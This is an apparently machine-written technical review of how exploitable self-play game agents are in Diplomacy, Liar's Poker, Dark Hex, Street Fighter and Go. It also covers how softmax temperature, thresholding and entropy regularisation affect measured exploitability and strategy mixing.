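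Another exploiter kept DORA's policy network unchanged and trained only the value network. It won 65.7%. The measured margin against the same DORA agent therefore ranged from 16 to 41 points, depending on the exploiter, so testing only the weakest one would have greatly understated how exploitable DORA is.

That weakest exploiter is the most like SBR, because it chose among actions suggested by a network that had never learned to exploit anyone. SBR's value network hasn't learned to do so either. The exploiter that trained both networks learned to suggest more damaging actions and to steer towards positions where DORA would be easy to exploit later. The strongest SBR exploiter partly compensated by drawing many candidate actions from two networks, but its 34-point margin could still be well below what a trained exploiter would achieve against the same agents.

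DORA's own candidate actions also left out some important ones. When DORA searched for additional actions during play, the best exploiter's win rate fell from 90.5% to 85.8%. In one position from a game against a human, an earlier version of the agent rated its army as safe because its candidate actions did not include two replies among more than four million possible ones. The human found one of them, and the agent lost the army.

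The paper gives two reasons why a superhuman agent can be this exploitable. First, in games with many possible actions, play can improve far beyond human level, and one superhuman Go program can beat another almost every time without any special training against it. Second, in games with simultaneous moves, exploiting a fixed agent is easier than playing in a way that is hard to exploit, because the exploiter doesn't have to carefully balance the probabilities of its own actions.

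### A falling curve in Liar's Poker

Unlike the two Diplomacy studies, *Beyond Reasoning* (Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues, 2025) tracked an agent's exploitability through training. The agent, Solly, plays a small version of Liar's Poker in which three players each hold three hidden digits, which can be 1, 2 or 3. On each turn, a player either makes a higher bid about all nine digits, such as "at least four 2s", or challenges the last bid. If both opponents challenge, the bidder can let the bid stand or, once, raise it. The bidder wins one unit from each opponent if the final bid is correct and loses one to each if it is wrong.

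Solly learned by self-play, using a method that DeepMind developed for the two-player board game Stratego. The method has strong convergence guarantees for two players but none for three.

Dewey and colleagues saved checkpoints of Solly throughout training and trained a deep Q-network to play against each one. A deep Q-network is a neural network that estimates the eventual reward of each available action and normally picks the action with the highest estimate. It played one seat, and two copies of Solly with a fixed policy played the others. They trained a separate exploiter for each seat so that an advantage from bidding early or late could not distort the average.

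The exploiters earned about 1.0 unit per round against a checkpoint from only 10,000 steps into training, and about 0.25 against later checkpoints. A player can earn at most 2 units per round, by making a correct final bid every time. Since the game is zero-sum, identical players average 0 across the three seats, so the exploiters' average earnings are a lower bound on Solly's exploitability.

Each exploiter trained for one million steps, whereas Solly had trained on billions of hands. The exploiter's network had three hidden layers of 64 units, and a network four times as wide, trained on larger batches, did no better. Dewey and colleagues say this confirms that network size did not limit the scores, but they still describe the scores as lower bounds. Longer training, a different learning method or starting from Solly's own network could each raise them.

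The later exploiter score of about 0.25 does not seem to depend on how Solly's training extends the two-player method to three players. The researchers tried two ways of doing this. One learned faster, but both led to the same long-term score.

Solly also played about as well as very strong human players. In 100 hands against two experienced former Wall Street players, it won 0.17 units per hand, with a standard error of 0.15. So a fairly simple learner with a million steps of practice could win steadily against an agent that these players did not beat.

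### Exact results in two-player games

In smaller games, researchers can measure exploitability without relying on an exploiter's skill. Fan and Farina did this for three two-player games with hidden information: a version of noughts and crosses with hidden moves, Dark Hex on a nine-cell board, and Liar's Dice with two five-sided dice per player. Liar's Dice has about 52 million distinguishable situations, and the other two have between 23 and 28 million each.

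They aimed to reduce a source of noise in self-play. Standard methods estimate an action's value partly from what happens later in a sampled game, which depends on the players' later random choices. In games where good play is random, this noise never goes away. Their method, VRPO, trains a network to estimate the value of every available action and averages over the possible later choices instead of relying on the sampled ones.

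With standard settings and the same number of training games, VRPO had lower exploitability than all four methods they compared it with:

| Game | VRPO | Best other method | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Hex | 0.079 | 0.124 | 36% |
| Hidden-move noughts and crosses | 0.090 | 0.117 | 23% |
| Liar's Dice | 0.092 | 0.111 | 17% |

In Dark Hex, a win scores +1, a loss scores −1, and there are no draws, so a value of 0.079 means that even a perfect exploiter would win only about 54% of its games, averaged over both seats. This is an upper bound for any exploiter, unlike the scores against DORA or Solly.

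Fan and Farina report that VRPO's exploitability was more than 15% below that of tuned versions of the other methods. The advantage was smaller in an additional experiment that varied how strongly training pushed each policy towards choosing all actions with equal probability. With each method at its best setting from that experiment, VRPO's advantage was about 9% in Dark Hex, 14% in noughts and crosses and 3% in Liar's Dice.

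The strength of the push towards uniform play mattered more than the choice of method. Cutting it to a fifth of the standard level raised VRPO's exploitability from 0.086 to 0.232 in Dark Hex and from 0.099 to 0.330 in Liar's Dice. Self-play can therefore produce a fairly sound agent or a much more exploitable one in the same game, with the same algorithm and amount of training.

These results compare finished agents, so they don't show how exploitability changes during training. They also cover only two-player games. Fan and Farina also trained agents for the three-player card game Dou Dizhu, but the game is far too large to calculate exploitability exactly, and they judged those agents by matches against other programs.

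### Street Fighter agents that almost always lose

Zihan Ding's doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning* (2026; not the 2024 overview of the same name), includes a before-and-after test in the two-player video game Street Fighter II. The agents played from screen images, and both sides used the same character. Training began with an agent that had practised only against the game's hardest built-in opponent. Five methods then trained it further against other learning agents.

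To test an agent, Ding fixed its policy and trained an exploiter against it until the exploiter stopped improving. All the exploiters used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning method. Their win rates, averaged over three training runs, were:

| How the tested agent trained | Agent on the left | Agent on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in opponent only (starting agent) | 99% | 99% |
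| Both sides learn at once | 96% | 91% |
| Both learn at once, one much more slowly | 96% | 90% |
| Against an even mix of past opponents | 100% | 95% |
| Against an equilibrium mix of past opponents | 97% | 88% |
| In a league that includes dedicated exploiters | 94% | 94% |

Most of the agents became slightly less exploitable, but all of them remained close to the worst possible result, whereas an equal opponent would win only 50% of the time. The order of the five methods is also unclear because the uncertainties are up to five points.

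The agents differed much more in ordinary strength than in exploitability. Ding rated them with the Elo system, which raises a player's rating after a win, especially over a highly rated opponent. The best left-side agent from the league had a rating of 1682, about 600 points above the best one trained against an even mix of past opponents. The exploiters had a 94% win rate against the league agent and 100% against the other.

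People could also beat the agents fairly consistently with simple tactics, such as staying in a defensive posture and kicking low at the right moment, although the agents defended themselves sensibly when a person attacked. The thesis does not give a win rate for these games.

### Superhuman Go programs with a shared weakness

Go provides the clearest evidence that a very strong agent can also have a large weakness. The 2022 attack on KataGo also worked against other superhuman Go programs without further training. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, human experts could learn the method and consistently beat such programs without computer help.

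Training KataGo against the attack did not remove the underlying weakness. The defended version from the 2024 study resisted the attack only until the attacker had trained further. An agent can therefore learn to block one exploiter without becoming less exploitable overall, so a falling curve from a single exploiter may not mean that exploitability fell.

Go has no hidden information or simultaneous moves, so a good player does not need to choose at random. Predictable choices could partly explain why the agents in Diplomacy and Street Fighter were exploitable, but they cannot explain KataGo's weakness, which was that it misjudged certain positions.

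### Why one curve falls and another stays flat

The tests differ in several ways at once:

| Tested agent | Players | Exploiter's access to the agent | Exploiter's result | Equal players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation agent, Diplomacy | 7 | Starts from its network, then plays it | At least 54% | 14.3% |
| Copy of SearchBot, Diplomacy | 7 | Starts from its network, then plays it | At least 42% | 14.3% |
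| DORA, France vs Austria | 2 | Black box | 77.0% | 50% |
| DORA, France vs Austria | 2 | Its networks and its probabilities each turn | 90.5% | 50% |
| Solly, later checkpoints | 3 | Plays it | About 0.25 units per round | 0 |
| VRPO agent, Dark Hex | 2 | All its probabilities | About 54% | 50% |
| Street Fighter agents | 2 | Plays them | 88% to 100% | 50% |

Agents in two-player games are at both extremes, from 54% in Dark Hex to 100% in Street Fighter, so the number of players does not explain the pattern.

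The starting point probably explains much of the difference between Solly and the Diplomacy agents. Solly's curve begins after 10,000 steps, when the agent had barely started to learn and any sensible opponent could exploit its mistakes. Anthony and colleagues began with a network that had already learned from human games, and the Street Fighter agents had already practised against the computer. Solly's curve might have been much flatter if it had started with a competent agent.

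The choice of exploiter could also produce a falling curve by itself. Dewey and colleagues gave their exploiters the same network design and the same million steps against every checkpoint. If Solly's remaining weaknesses took longer to find as training went on, the exploiters would earn less even if a perfect exploiter could earn as much as before. The Diplomacy results fit this explanation, since the clear fall appeared only with the few-shot exploiter, which used the same networks against every agent.

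Street Fighter is an exception to this, because the exploiters used the same method against every agent and their win rates barely fell. But the starting agent already lost 99% of its games, so win rates could not have shown whether it was much easier to beat than the later agents. The exploiters' learning curves might have shown such a difference.

Game size matters because self-play covers more of a small game. Dark Hex has about 29 billion game states, and Solly's game about 10¹⁷. In Diplomacy, a player often has more than 10²⁰ possible sets of orders on a single turn, so an agent can play for a long time without meeting the reply that would beat it. But even in Leduc poker, a tiny game by comparison, the agent that Timbers and colleagues trained was as exploitable as a random player. The training method must also be designed to produce sound play, and VRPO's results with different settings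 show how easily it can fail to do so.

What an exploiter knows about an agent can change how much it gains. SearchBot's search is random, so its final policy depends on a seed that its opponents don't know. In the one-turn problem for the first turn of Diplomacy, an exploiter that knew the seed could gain 0.0088, while one that knew only the average policy over 1,024 seeds could gain 0.0004. For the same reason, the exploiter that resumed DORA's training prepared for the average of three runs of DORA's search, while DORA chose its move from a separate fourth run.

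To help decide between these explanations, researchers could save a series of checkpoints from one training run and test each with two exploiters, one that learns from scratch on a fixed budget and one that starts from the checkpoint's own networks. If both exploiters did worse against later checkpoints, the agent would probably be losing weaknesses. If only the exploiter that learns from scratch did worse, the weaknesses would still be there but be harder to find.

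## Why does softmax temperature change measured exploitability?

Softmax temperature changes exploitability because it affects how predictable an agent is and how often it plays badly. An exploiter can guess most of the agent's moves at a low temperature, while at a high temperature the agent often plays moves that its own network scores as poor. Temperature also changes how much an exploiter can learn from a few samples, so part of the measured difference comes from the exploiter's limits.

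### The Diplomacy agents were least exploitable at 0.5

Anthony and colleagues tested the imitation network and the three final networks at temperatures between 0 and 1. They graphed the scores of the few-shot and best-found exploiters with one, two and four base profiles. They report that all four networks were least exploitable at t = 0.5. In the main text, they say only that agents are more exploitable at low temperatures, but a minimum at 0.5 means that agents are also more exploitable above 0.5.

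According to their captions, the tables of margins show each network at its most exploitable temperature, so the benefit of playing at t = 0.5 appears only in the graphs. The main matches used t = 0.1, which made the agents more exploitable than necessary. This is a reasonable choice against opponents such as DipNet, which never adapts and so cannot learn to exploit predictable play.

Gray and colleagues also chose a temperature of 0.5 when they trained exploiters, because this value minimised the exploitability of their imitation agent. They used the same temperature for the copy of SearchBot, but they do not say whether it also minimised that network's exploitability. DipNet and the imitation agent played at 0.5 against the two human experts but at 0.1 in matches between programs, so the experts faced less predictable versions of them.

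The agreement between the two papers is weaker evidence than it seems, because both groups started from similar networks trained on human games. A temperature such as 0.5 also has meaning only for a particular network. If someone doubled every score in a network, it would play at t = 1 exactly as it had at t = 0.5.

For an imitation network, t = 1 has a natural interpretation. The network learns to predict human orders, so its probabilities at t = 1 roughly match how often people gave each order in similar positions. Those orders include mistakes by weak players and occasional mistakes by strong ones. A somewhat lower temperature favours the most common orders, which probably removes many individual mistakes.

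Another experiment by Anthony and colleagues suggests that predictability matters a great deal at t = 0.1. They added an SBR search to a final IBR network and matched it against six ordinary networks. The search drew its base profiles from its own network at t = 0.1, so it had no access to its opponents' policies. These are the scores in the conference version, with and without the search:

| Single player | Against six imitation networks | Against six IBR networks from other runs |
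|---|---|---|
| IBR network | 24.1% | 13.6% |
| IBR network with SBR search | 31.8% | 39.8% |

The search added about 8 points against the imitation network but 26 against the IBR networks, even though the IBR networks are much stronger players. Networks trained in the same way probably choose similar orders at a low temperature, so the search could predict its opponents' orders from its own network. Its value function may also have suited these opponents better. The experiment does not separate the two explanations, but repeating it with the six opponents at t = 0.5 would help.

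### Predictable moves and bad moves

An invented example shows how the two effects combine. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match and the other wins if they differ. Here the agent is the player who wins if they differ, and it has an extra action, a blunder that always loses. The agent's network gives heads a score of 0.4, tails 0 and the blunder −2.

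A best responder who knows these scores always chooses heads, and so wins whenever the agent plays heads or blunders. Equal players would each win half the time. The best responder's margin over 50% is

½ × [P(heads) − P(tails)] + ½ × P(blunder)

The first term measures the agent's predictable preference for heads, and the second measures the cost of its blunders. At different temperatures, they come to:

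| Temperature | Heads | Tails | Blunder | Best responder wins | Points from predictability | Points from blunders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98.2% | 1.8% | 0.0% | 98% | 48.2 | 0.0 |
| 0.5 | 68.6% | 30.8% | 0.6% | 69% | 18.9 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 56.8% | 38.1% | 5.2% | 62% | 9.4 | 2.6 |
| 1.5 | 50.8% | 38.9% | 10.3% | 61% | 5.9 | 5.1 |
| 4 | 40.8% | 36.9% | 22.4% | 63% | 1.9 | 11.2 |

At t = 0.1, the agent never blunders in practice, but it loses almost every game because it nearly always plays heads. Raising the temperature reduces its losses until about t = 1.5. Beyond that, the extra blunders lose more games than the extra variety saves. At extremely high temperatures, the agent chooses all three actions equally often and the best responder wins two-thirds of the games.

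In Diplomacy, bad moves probably become a problem at lower temperatures than in games with fewer moves, because there are so many of them. Gray and colleagues give an average of 26 valid orders per unit. Suppose one order is good and scores 5 points more than each of the 25 bad ones. At t = 1, the unit receives a bad order 14% of the time, and a player with ten such units gives at least one bad order on 79% of turns. At t = 0.5, those figures fall to 0.1% and 1%. The example shows how a policy that rarely gives bad orders at t = 0.5 can give them often at t = 1, though it exaggerates the contrast because real positions usually offer several reasonable orders.

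### How much a few samples reveal

The best responder in the table knows the agent's exact probabilities, but the exploiters in the Diplomacy tests saw at most four sampled profiles per turn. Temperature affects how useful such a small sample is.

To see this, remove the blunder from the example and consider an exploiter who sees one sampled move and copies it. If the agent plays heads with probability p, the exploiter wins whenever the sampled move and the agent's actual move agree, which happens with probability

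p² + (1 − p)²

A slightly better-informed exploiter sees three sampled moves and plays whichever appears more often. Their results are:

| Temperature | Copies one sample | Follows the majority of three | Knows the probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 96% | 98% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 60% | 69% |
| 1 | 52% | 53% | 60% |

At t = 0.1, an exploiter who sees one sample does nearly as well as one with full knowledge. At t = 0.5, one sample gives the exploiter only 7 of the 19 percentage points available above 50%. If the agent plays its more likely move with probability p = ½ + e, an exploiter with full knowledge gains e over even odds, while one who copies a single sampled move gains 2e². The copier therefore gets a fraction 2e of the available margin, which shrinks as the agent's bias shrinks. At t = 0.5, even an exploiter who follows the majority of 15 samples wins only about 67% of the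 time.

The Diplomacy measurements probably have the same bias. An exploiter with four profiles may come fairly close to the agent's true exploitability at t = 0.1 but fall well short of it at t = 0.5 or 1. The agents may really be less exploitable at 0.5, as the matching-pennies agent is, but a test with few profiles would tend to exaggerate the improvement.

Using few samples can also change which temperature appears best. Suppose the agent can blunder again, and the copier tosses a coin whenever the sampled move is a blunder. The copier then wins least often at about t = 0.9, but the best responder wins least often at about t = 1.5. Someone who tested this agent only with the copier would recommend the wrong temperature. Similarly, with 16 or 64 profiles, the Diplomacy networks might turn out safest at a temperature other than 0.5.

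Unlike the copier, SBR also depends on a value network, which was trained on games between training targets. In a test game, the outcome it must predict depends on how the tested agent plays at the chosen temperature. Its predictions may therefore be more accurate at some temperatures than at others, which would change the exploiter's score even if the agent's true exploitability stayed the same.

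### Removing rare moves without sharpening the rest

Lowering the temperature removes bad moves, but it also makes the agent favour its top choice more strongly. Developers can avoid this side effect by deleting the rarest actions and keeping the others in the same proportions.

Poker researchers have long studied the effect of removing unlikely actions from a strategy. They often solve a smaller version of a game, which treats similar situations as identical, and then use the solution in the full game. *Strategy Purification and Thresholding*, by Ganzfried, Sandholm and Waugh, describes two ways to modify that solution before using it. Purification always plays the most probable action, as a softmax does when the temperature approaches zero. Thresholding is milder and deletes only the actions below a chosen probability, then rescales the remaining probabilities. *Strategy Purification*,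 an earlier extended abstract by the same researchers, reports that both methods lead to significantly stronger play than using the solution unchanged.

This seems to contradict the matching-pennies example, where purification would be disastrous, but the choice of opponent explains part of the difference. *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* (2015) describes simulations with random games in which each player had four actions. The researchers solved a version with three actions per player, purified the solution and played it against an equilibrium strategy for the full game. Purification improved the results, but an equilibrium opponent does not change its play to exploit anyone. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, even a player who always chooses rock breaks even against an equilibrium opponent.

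A more relevant result from the same article is that some thresholding reduced the worst-case exploitability of one program that played limit Texas hold'em. The article calls it surprising that better results need not make a program more exploitable, and says there is little theory to explain why these methods work so consistently. One plausible reason is that some rare actions are errors left over from the simplified game or from an unfinished calculation. Deleting them removes a weakness and, if they were rare enough, hardly makes the agent more predictable.

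DeepNash, DeepMind's program for the board game Stratego, uses a similar clean-up. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that a game can last 2,000 moves, so even very unlikely actions will appear several times. If a player makes 1,000 moves and has a 0.1% chance of a serious mistake on each, the chance of at least one is 63%. An exact equilibrium would presumably give such mistakes zero probability, but a trained network rarely outputs exactly zero.

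DeepNash's developers therefore adjust the finished policy in two steps. First, they delete all actions whose probability is below a threshold and rescale the others, unless this would leave no actions. Then they go through the remaining actions from most to least probable, rounding each probability up to the next multiple of 1/n, and discard the rest once the total reaches 1. They designed the procedure to remove very rare moves without making the agent so deterministic that opponents could exploit it.

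The following invented policy shows how each step differs from a lower temperature. The threshold is 15% and n is 5, chosen to make the effects easy to see:

| Treatment | Action A | Action B | Action C | Action D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | 30.0% | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 74.7% | 22.2% | 2.5% | 0.6% |
| Thresholding only | 64.7% | 35.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Rounding only | 60.0% | 40.0% | 0% | 0% |

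The lower temperature makes A much more dominant but still leaves some chance of C and D. Thresholding removes C and D and keeps the original ratio between A and B. Rounding changes that ratio slightly, in this case making the mix more even.

Thresholding also avoids the trade-off in matching pennies. If we take the policy at t = 1, delete the blunder, which has a probability of 5%, and then flatten the remaining probabilities with a temperature of 4, the best responder would win only 52% of games, compared with 61% at the best temperature without thresholding. Thresholding helps here because the rare action is bad. In poker, a good player may need to bluff occasionally with a particular hand, so a threshold that removed the bluff could make the agent more exploitable.

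SearchBot has two related safeguards. Gray and colleagues limited its search to the imitation agent's most probable actions, usually five times as many actions as the player had units. The search also computes a new policy on every iteration, and in theory SearchBot should play the average of these policies. It instead plays the last one, because the average may still include poor actions from early in the search.

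### Randomness during training

Developers can also encourage variety while an agent is still learning, with an entropy bonus like the one that Gray and colleagues used to train their exploiter. Researchers call this entropy regularisation, and they often call the weight on the bonus a temperature too. For a single decision with action values Q(a), the agent maximises

Σ π(a)Q(a) + τH(π)

where H(π) is the policy's entropy and τ sets the size of the bonus. The best policy for this objective gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q(a)/τ), which is exactly a softmax with temperature τ.

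The two temperatures have different effects, although they share a formula. Softmax temperature applied after training acts on fixed scores, so it can weaken the matching-pennies agent's preference for heads but never reverse or fully remove it. During training, the opponent also learns. If the agent favours heads, the opponent chooses heads more often, which makes heads less valuable to the agent. At the equilibrium of the regularised game, the agent plays heads and tails equally often, whatever the size of the bonus. Too large a bonus still causes blunders.

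The push towards uniform play in Fan and Farina's training has the same effect as an entropy bonus. It stays constant for 500 rounds and then gradually falls to half its initial weight by round 2,000. Weakening it made the VRPO agents much more exploitable, but strengthening it beyond the standard weight of 0.1 also raised their exploitability:

| Initial weight | Dark Hex | Hidden-move noughts and crosses | Liar's Dice |
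|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.232 | 0.325 | 0.330 |
| 0.05 | 0.102 | 0.140 | 0.127 |
| 0.1 | 0.086 | 0.089 | 0.099 |
| 0.2 | 0.107 | 0.107 | 0.129 |

The other four methods mostly did best at 0.05, so no single weight suits every algorithm. The best responder in these tests is exact, so the pattern cannot come from an exploiter with too few samples. However, Fan and Farina measured every agent at a softmax temperature of 1. An agent trained with a weight of 0.2 may have learned a sound policy but still make too many exploratory moves, and slightly lowering the temperature after training could then make it less exploitable. Testing each agent at several temperatures would show how far changing the temperature can compensate for the training weight.

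Anthony and colleagues saw a similar effect in Colonel Blotto. They ran a version of fictitious play in which players respond with a softmax over action values instead of always choosing the best action. At higher temperatures, learning stopped further from a Nash equilibrium. In the three-player game, learning got closer at 0.01, the lowest temperature they tried, but seemed unstable in long runs.

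A theoretical paper from 2026 gives another possible benefit of entropy regularisation. Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026), in *Matching Multiple Experts*, study agents that learn by imitating players who are in equilibrium. Small copying errors can make such agents very exploitable, because a best responder may steer the game into situations where the errors matter. The paper limits the damage with a quantity δ(ε), which describes how far a player's best response can move from the expert's policy when the other players' policies change by ε on average. With n players and a copying error of ε,

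largest gain ≤ [2nε + δ(ε)] ÷ (1 − γ)²

where γ, a number below 1, sets how much future rewards count. If small errors barely change the best response, δ is small and the agent cannot be very exploitable.

Bergerault and colleagues tested how entropy regularisation affects δ in a two-player game of tag on a six-square grid. They computed the regularised equilibrium, added random noise to create 250 imperfect imitations of it, and found the best responses to them. A higher entropy temperature generally lowered δ, which strengthened the guarantee.

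A higher temperature need not reduce the actual gain, because the formula gives a worst-case limit that a particular game may never approach. In the tag game γ is 0.8, so the formula multiplies δ by 25. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, so no player could gain more than 10. If regularisation halved δ from 1 to 0.5, that part of the limit would fall from 25 to 12.5, which is still above the maximum possible gain. The experiment shows that regularisation can make best responses more stable, but it provides no evidence about whether raising the softmax temperature of a finished Diplomacy agent makes it safer.

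### The temperature behind a published figure

Researchers still choose different temperatures for different tests, sometimes within one paper. Fan and Farina computed exact exploitability at t = 1 in their three smaller games. In Dou Dizhu they used t = 0, so the agent always played its top-ranked action, and it averaged a gain of 0.152 points per game against PerfectDou, the previous best program. In heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em they used t = 0.1, and the agent beat Slumbot by an average of 33 thousandths of a big blind per hand over a million hands, with a stated uncertainty of 19 thousandths.

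Fan and Farina lower the temperature because regularisation leaves exploratory actions in the finished policy. For example, the hold'em agent has to train on hands in which a player bets everything at the start, although good players rarely do this. They describe a lower temperature as the simplest way to remove such actions, and mention clean-up rules and search as more refined alternatives.

This is sensible for matches against fixed programs, but the low exploitability in the smaller games is weak evidence about the agents that played the matches, which were different networks playing different games at much lower temperatures. At t = 0, an opponent with a copy of the Dou Dizhu agent could work out exactly what it would play with any hand. After each play, the opponent could narrow down the agent's hidden cards by ruling out every hand with which it would have played differently.

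Temperature can even change which improvements to an agent seem worthwhile. Gray and colleagues built their imitation agent in stages and tested most of the versions against six copies of DipNet, once with all seven players at t = 0.5 and once with all seven at t = 0.1:

| Version of the imitation agent | Score at t = 0.5 | Score at t = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| After changes to the part that reads the board | 15.0% | 19.8% |
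| Final version | 19.9% | 20.2% |

Between these versions, the researchers changed the training data and several parts of the network. The changes raised the score by almost five points at t = 0.5 but made hardly any difference at t = 0.1. They may mainly have reduced the number of poor orders the agent gave at the higher temperature.

An exploitability figure therefore applies to a network at one temperature, and it is most informative about an agent's matches if the agent played them at that temperature. In games such as Dark Hex, testing other temperatures takes little extra work, because researchers only need to recalculate the probabilities and run the best-response program again.

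## What do the results show about strategy mixing in self-play?

Anthony and colleagues found that the Diplomacy agents were more exploitable at low temperatures, where their orders vary less. They take this as a sign that the agents "usefully mix strategies". That is true in the limited sense that variety makes the agents harder to exploit. But changing the temperature does not test whether self-play taught the agents to mix usefully in the stronger sense of choosing each action about as often as an equilibrium player does.

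Even an untrained network can show the same pattern. Suppose one happens to score rock 0.1, paper 0 and scissors −0.1 in rock-paper-scissors. At t = 1 it plays the three moves 36.7%, 33.2% and 30.1% of the time, and a best responder gains 0.067 per game. At t = 0.1 it plays rock 66.5% of the time and scissors only 9.0%, and the best responder gains 0.575. Reducing the network's variety makes it almost nine times as exploitable, even though it never learned that variety through training.

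The imitation network is also least exploitable at t = 0.5, although it was not trained by self-play. Its variety comes from human games, in which different people give different orders in similar positions. The trained networks started as copies of it and kept drawing half their candidates from it, so they may have inherited some of their variety. To credit self-play, researchers would have to show that the trained networks benefit more from mixing than the imitation network does, a comparison Anthony and colleagues do not make.

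The effect of temperature depends on the game, since lower temperatures make agents less exploitable in the majority game, whereas predictable play seems easier to exploit in Diplomacy. But the exploiters saw at most four base profiles per turn, and any added randomness, whether well chosen or not, makes such a small sample less informative.

### Shuffling the probabilities

A better test would compare the agent with a copy that is just as random but assigns its probabilities to the wrong actions. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) uses a game that illustrates this. Two players each choose heads or tails. Player 1 scores 1 if both choose heads, 2 if both choose tails and 0 if they differ, and player 2 loses whatever player 1 scores. In the only equilibrium, both players choose heads two-thirds of the time and player 1 averages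 0.667.

Suppose player 1 has learned to choose heads 65% of the time. Swapping the two probabilities gives a policy with exactly the same entropy:

| Player 1's policy | Heads | Exploitability at t = 1 | Exploitability at t = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 65% | 0.017 | 0.66 |
| Shuffled | 35% | 0.317 | 0.66 |

Both policies become far more exploitable at low temperature, so the temperature test cannot distinguish them. The shuffle raises exploitability from 0.017 to 0.317 without changing how random the player is, so it can be used to distinguish them.

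In Diplomacy, shuffling the probabilities of all an agent's possible orders would make terrible moves likely, and the agent would then lose simply through bad play. Researchers could instead sample a few dozen sets of orders from the network, keep those that its value function rates almost equally, and swap probabilities only among these. The exploiter would need to draw its base profiles from the shuffled policy, with the same swaps that the six agents use on that turn. It would also need enough profiles to detect a moderate bias.

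If the shuffled agents were much easier to exploit than the originals, the learned proportions would matter. If the shuffled and original agents did equally well, the agents would be benefiting from variety alone. Anthony and colleagues did not run a test like this.

### Where mixing can come from

Plain self-play does not reliably produce a good mix of strategies. Rudolph and colleagues point out that some learning algorithms cannot represent a random policy because they always choose the action with the highest estimated value. Policy-gradient methods, which adjust the action probabilities directly, can represent a random policy, but in self-play they generally cycle or behave chaotically instead of settling at an equilibrium.

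Fictitious play gets its mix by averaging past policies. One way to play the average is to pick a past iteration at random before each game and follow its policy to the end. Each of those policies may be completely predictable, but an opponent does not know which one it faces. Even in two-player zero-sum games, the average may approach equilibrium very slowly. Anthony and colleagues cite a guarantee that the distance from equilibrium after T rounds shrinks at least in proportion to

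T^(−1/(m + n − 2))

where m and n are the numbers of actions the players have. For rock-paper-scissors the exponent is −1/4, so getting ten times closer could take 10,000 times as many rounds. With three or more players, fictitious play may never reach a Nash equilibrium.

Mixing can also come from randomness in the improvement step. Suppose the current policy plays rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25%. An exact best responder always plays paper, and a network that copied it would lose every game to scissors. SBR with one base profile samples a single move from that policy and plays whatever beats it. It therefore plays paper 50% of the time, scissors 25% and rock 25%, and a network that copies it stays mixed.

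However, the new network is just as exploitable as the old one. Its bias has moved from rock to paper, and further rounds would move it to scissors and back to rock, with the best responder gaining 0.25 each time. Averaging the policies from those three rounds gives exactly a third of each move. In this example, randomness prevents the worst outcome and averaging corrects the proportions. With a very large number of profiles, SBR would respond more accurately but would play paper almost every time.

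Entropy regularisation also produces mixing. If every player trains with an entropy bonus of weight τ, the stable outcome is a quantal response equilibrium. Each player's policy is then a softmax at temperature τ over the average scores of its actions, given that the others play the same way. Players sometimes choose worse actions, but the worse an action is, the less often they choose it. As τ approaches zero, players stop making mistakes, and the limit is a Nash equilibrium.

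For player 1 in the heads-or-tails game above, the quantal response equilibrium gives:

| Weight τ | Player 1 chooses heads | Player 1's exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.8% | 0.188 |
| 0.1 | 64.1% | 0.026 |
| 0.01 | 66.4% | 0.002 |

With a large bonus, player 1 mixes almost evenly and is quite exploitable, because the right mix is uneven. *The Harder Path* (2026) generalises this trade-off to two-player zero-sum games, where the exploitability of the regularised equilibrium is at most proportional to τ. For the same reason, as *NashDreamer* notes, an algorithm with a constant pull towards uniform play settles at a quantal response equilibrium, where exploitability is above zero. Training with an entropy bonus can therefore produce a policy that mixes a lot but in noticeably wrong proportions, unless the bonus shrinks over time.

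Anthony and colleagues proved a related result for any number of players. If all players use a version of fictitious play with softmax responses at temperature τ, their joint play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium to within τ times the difference between the largest and smallest possible entropy. For a player with 66 actions and τ = 0.01, that bound is 0.01 × ln 66, or about 0.04.

### Colonel Blotto

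Anthony and colleagues compared these sources of mixing in the one-turn game Colonel Blotto. In the basic version, two players each divide 10 coins between three fields, so each has 66 possible allocations. Whoever wins more fields scores +1 and the other scores −1.

Any fixed allocation loses to another that takes two coins from one field and adds one to each of the others. For example, 5-4-1 beats 4-3-3 on the first two fields. Iterated best response (IBR) with exact responses always gives a player a fixed allocation, which the next opponent can beat. The players' combined possible gain (NashConv) therefore stays at its maximum of 2, however long training lasts. Fictitious play steadily reduced NashConv in the same game.

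The researchers also tried a version of IBR that chooses at random among the allocations tied for best response. Its policies were no longer fully exploitable, but NashConv did not fall over time. This is the clearest evidence in the paper that randomizing does not by itself bring policies closer to equilibrium.

The games in these experiments ranged widely in size. For four of them, Anthony and colleagues also report how much faster fictitious play came within a NashConv of about 0.2 when it used SBR, with 10 profiles and 50 candidates, instead of exact responses:

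| Players | Coins | Fields | Allocations per player | Combinations | Times faster with SBR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 3 | 66 | 4,356 | – |
| 2 | 30 | 3 | 496 | 246,016 | 1,203 |
| 2 | 15 | 4 | 816 | 665,856 | 1,421 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | 1,001 | 1,002,001 | 2,400 |
| 2 | 10 | 6 | 3,003 | 9,018,009 | 2,834 |
| 3 | 10 | 3 | 66 | 287,496 | – |
| 4 | 8 | 3 | 45 | 4,100,625 | – |
| 5 | 6 | 3 | 28 | 17,210,368 | – |

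For the games with more than two players, the researchers mainly measured the distance to a coarse correlated equilibrium. This distance is the sum of what each player could gain by committing to one allocation instead of following the group's recorded play. In the four- and five-player games, fictitious play with 64 profiles and 64 candidates came within 0.3 of equilibrium. With exact responses, it was still more than three times further away after six hours.

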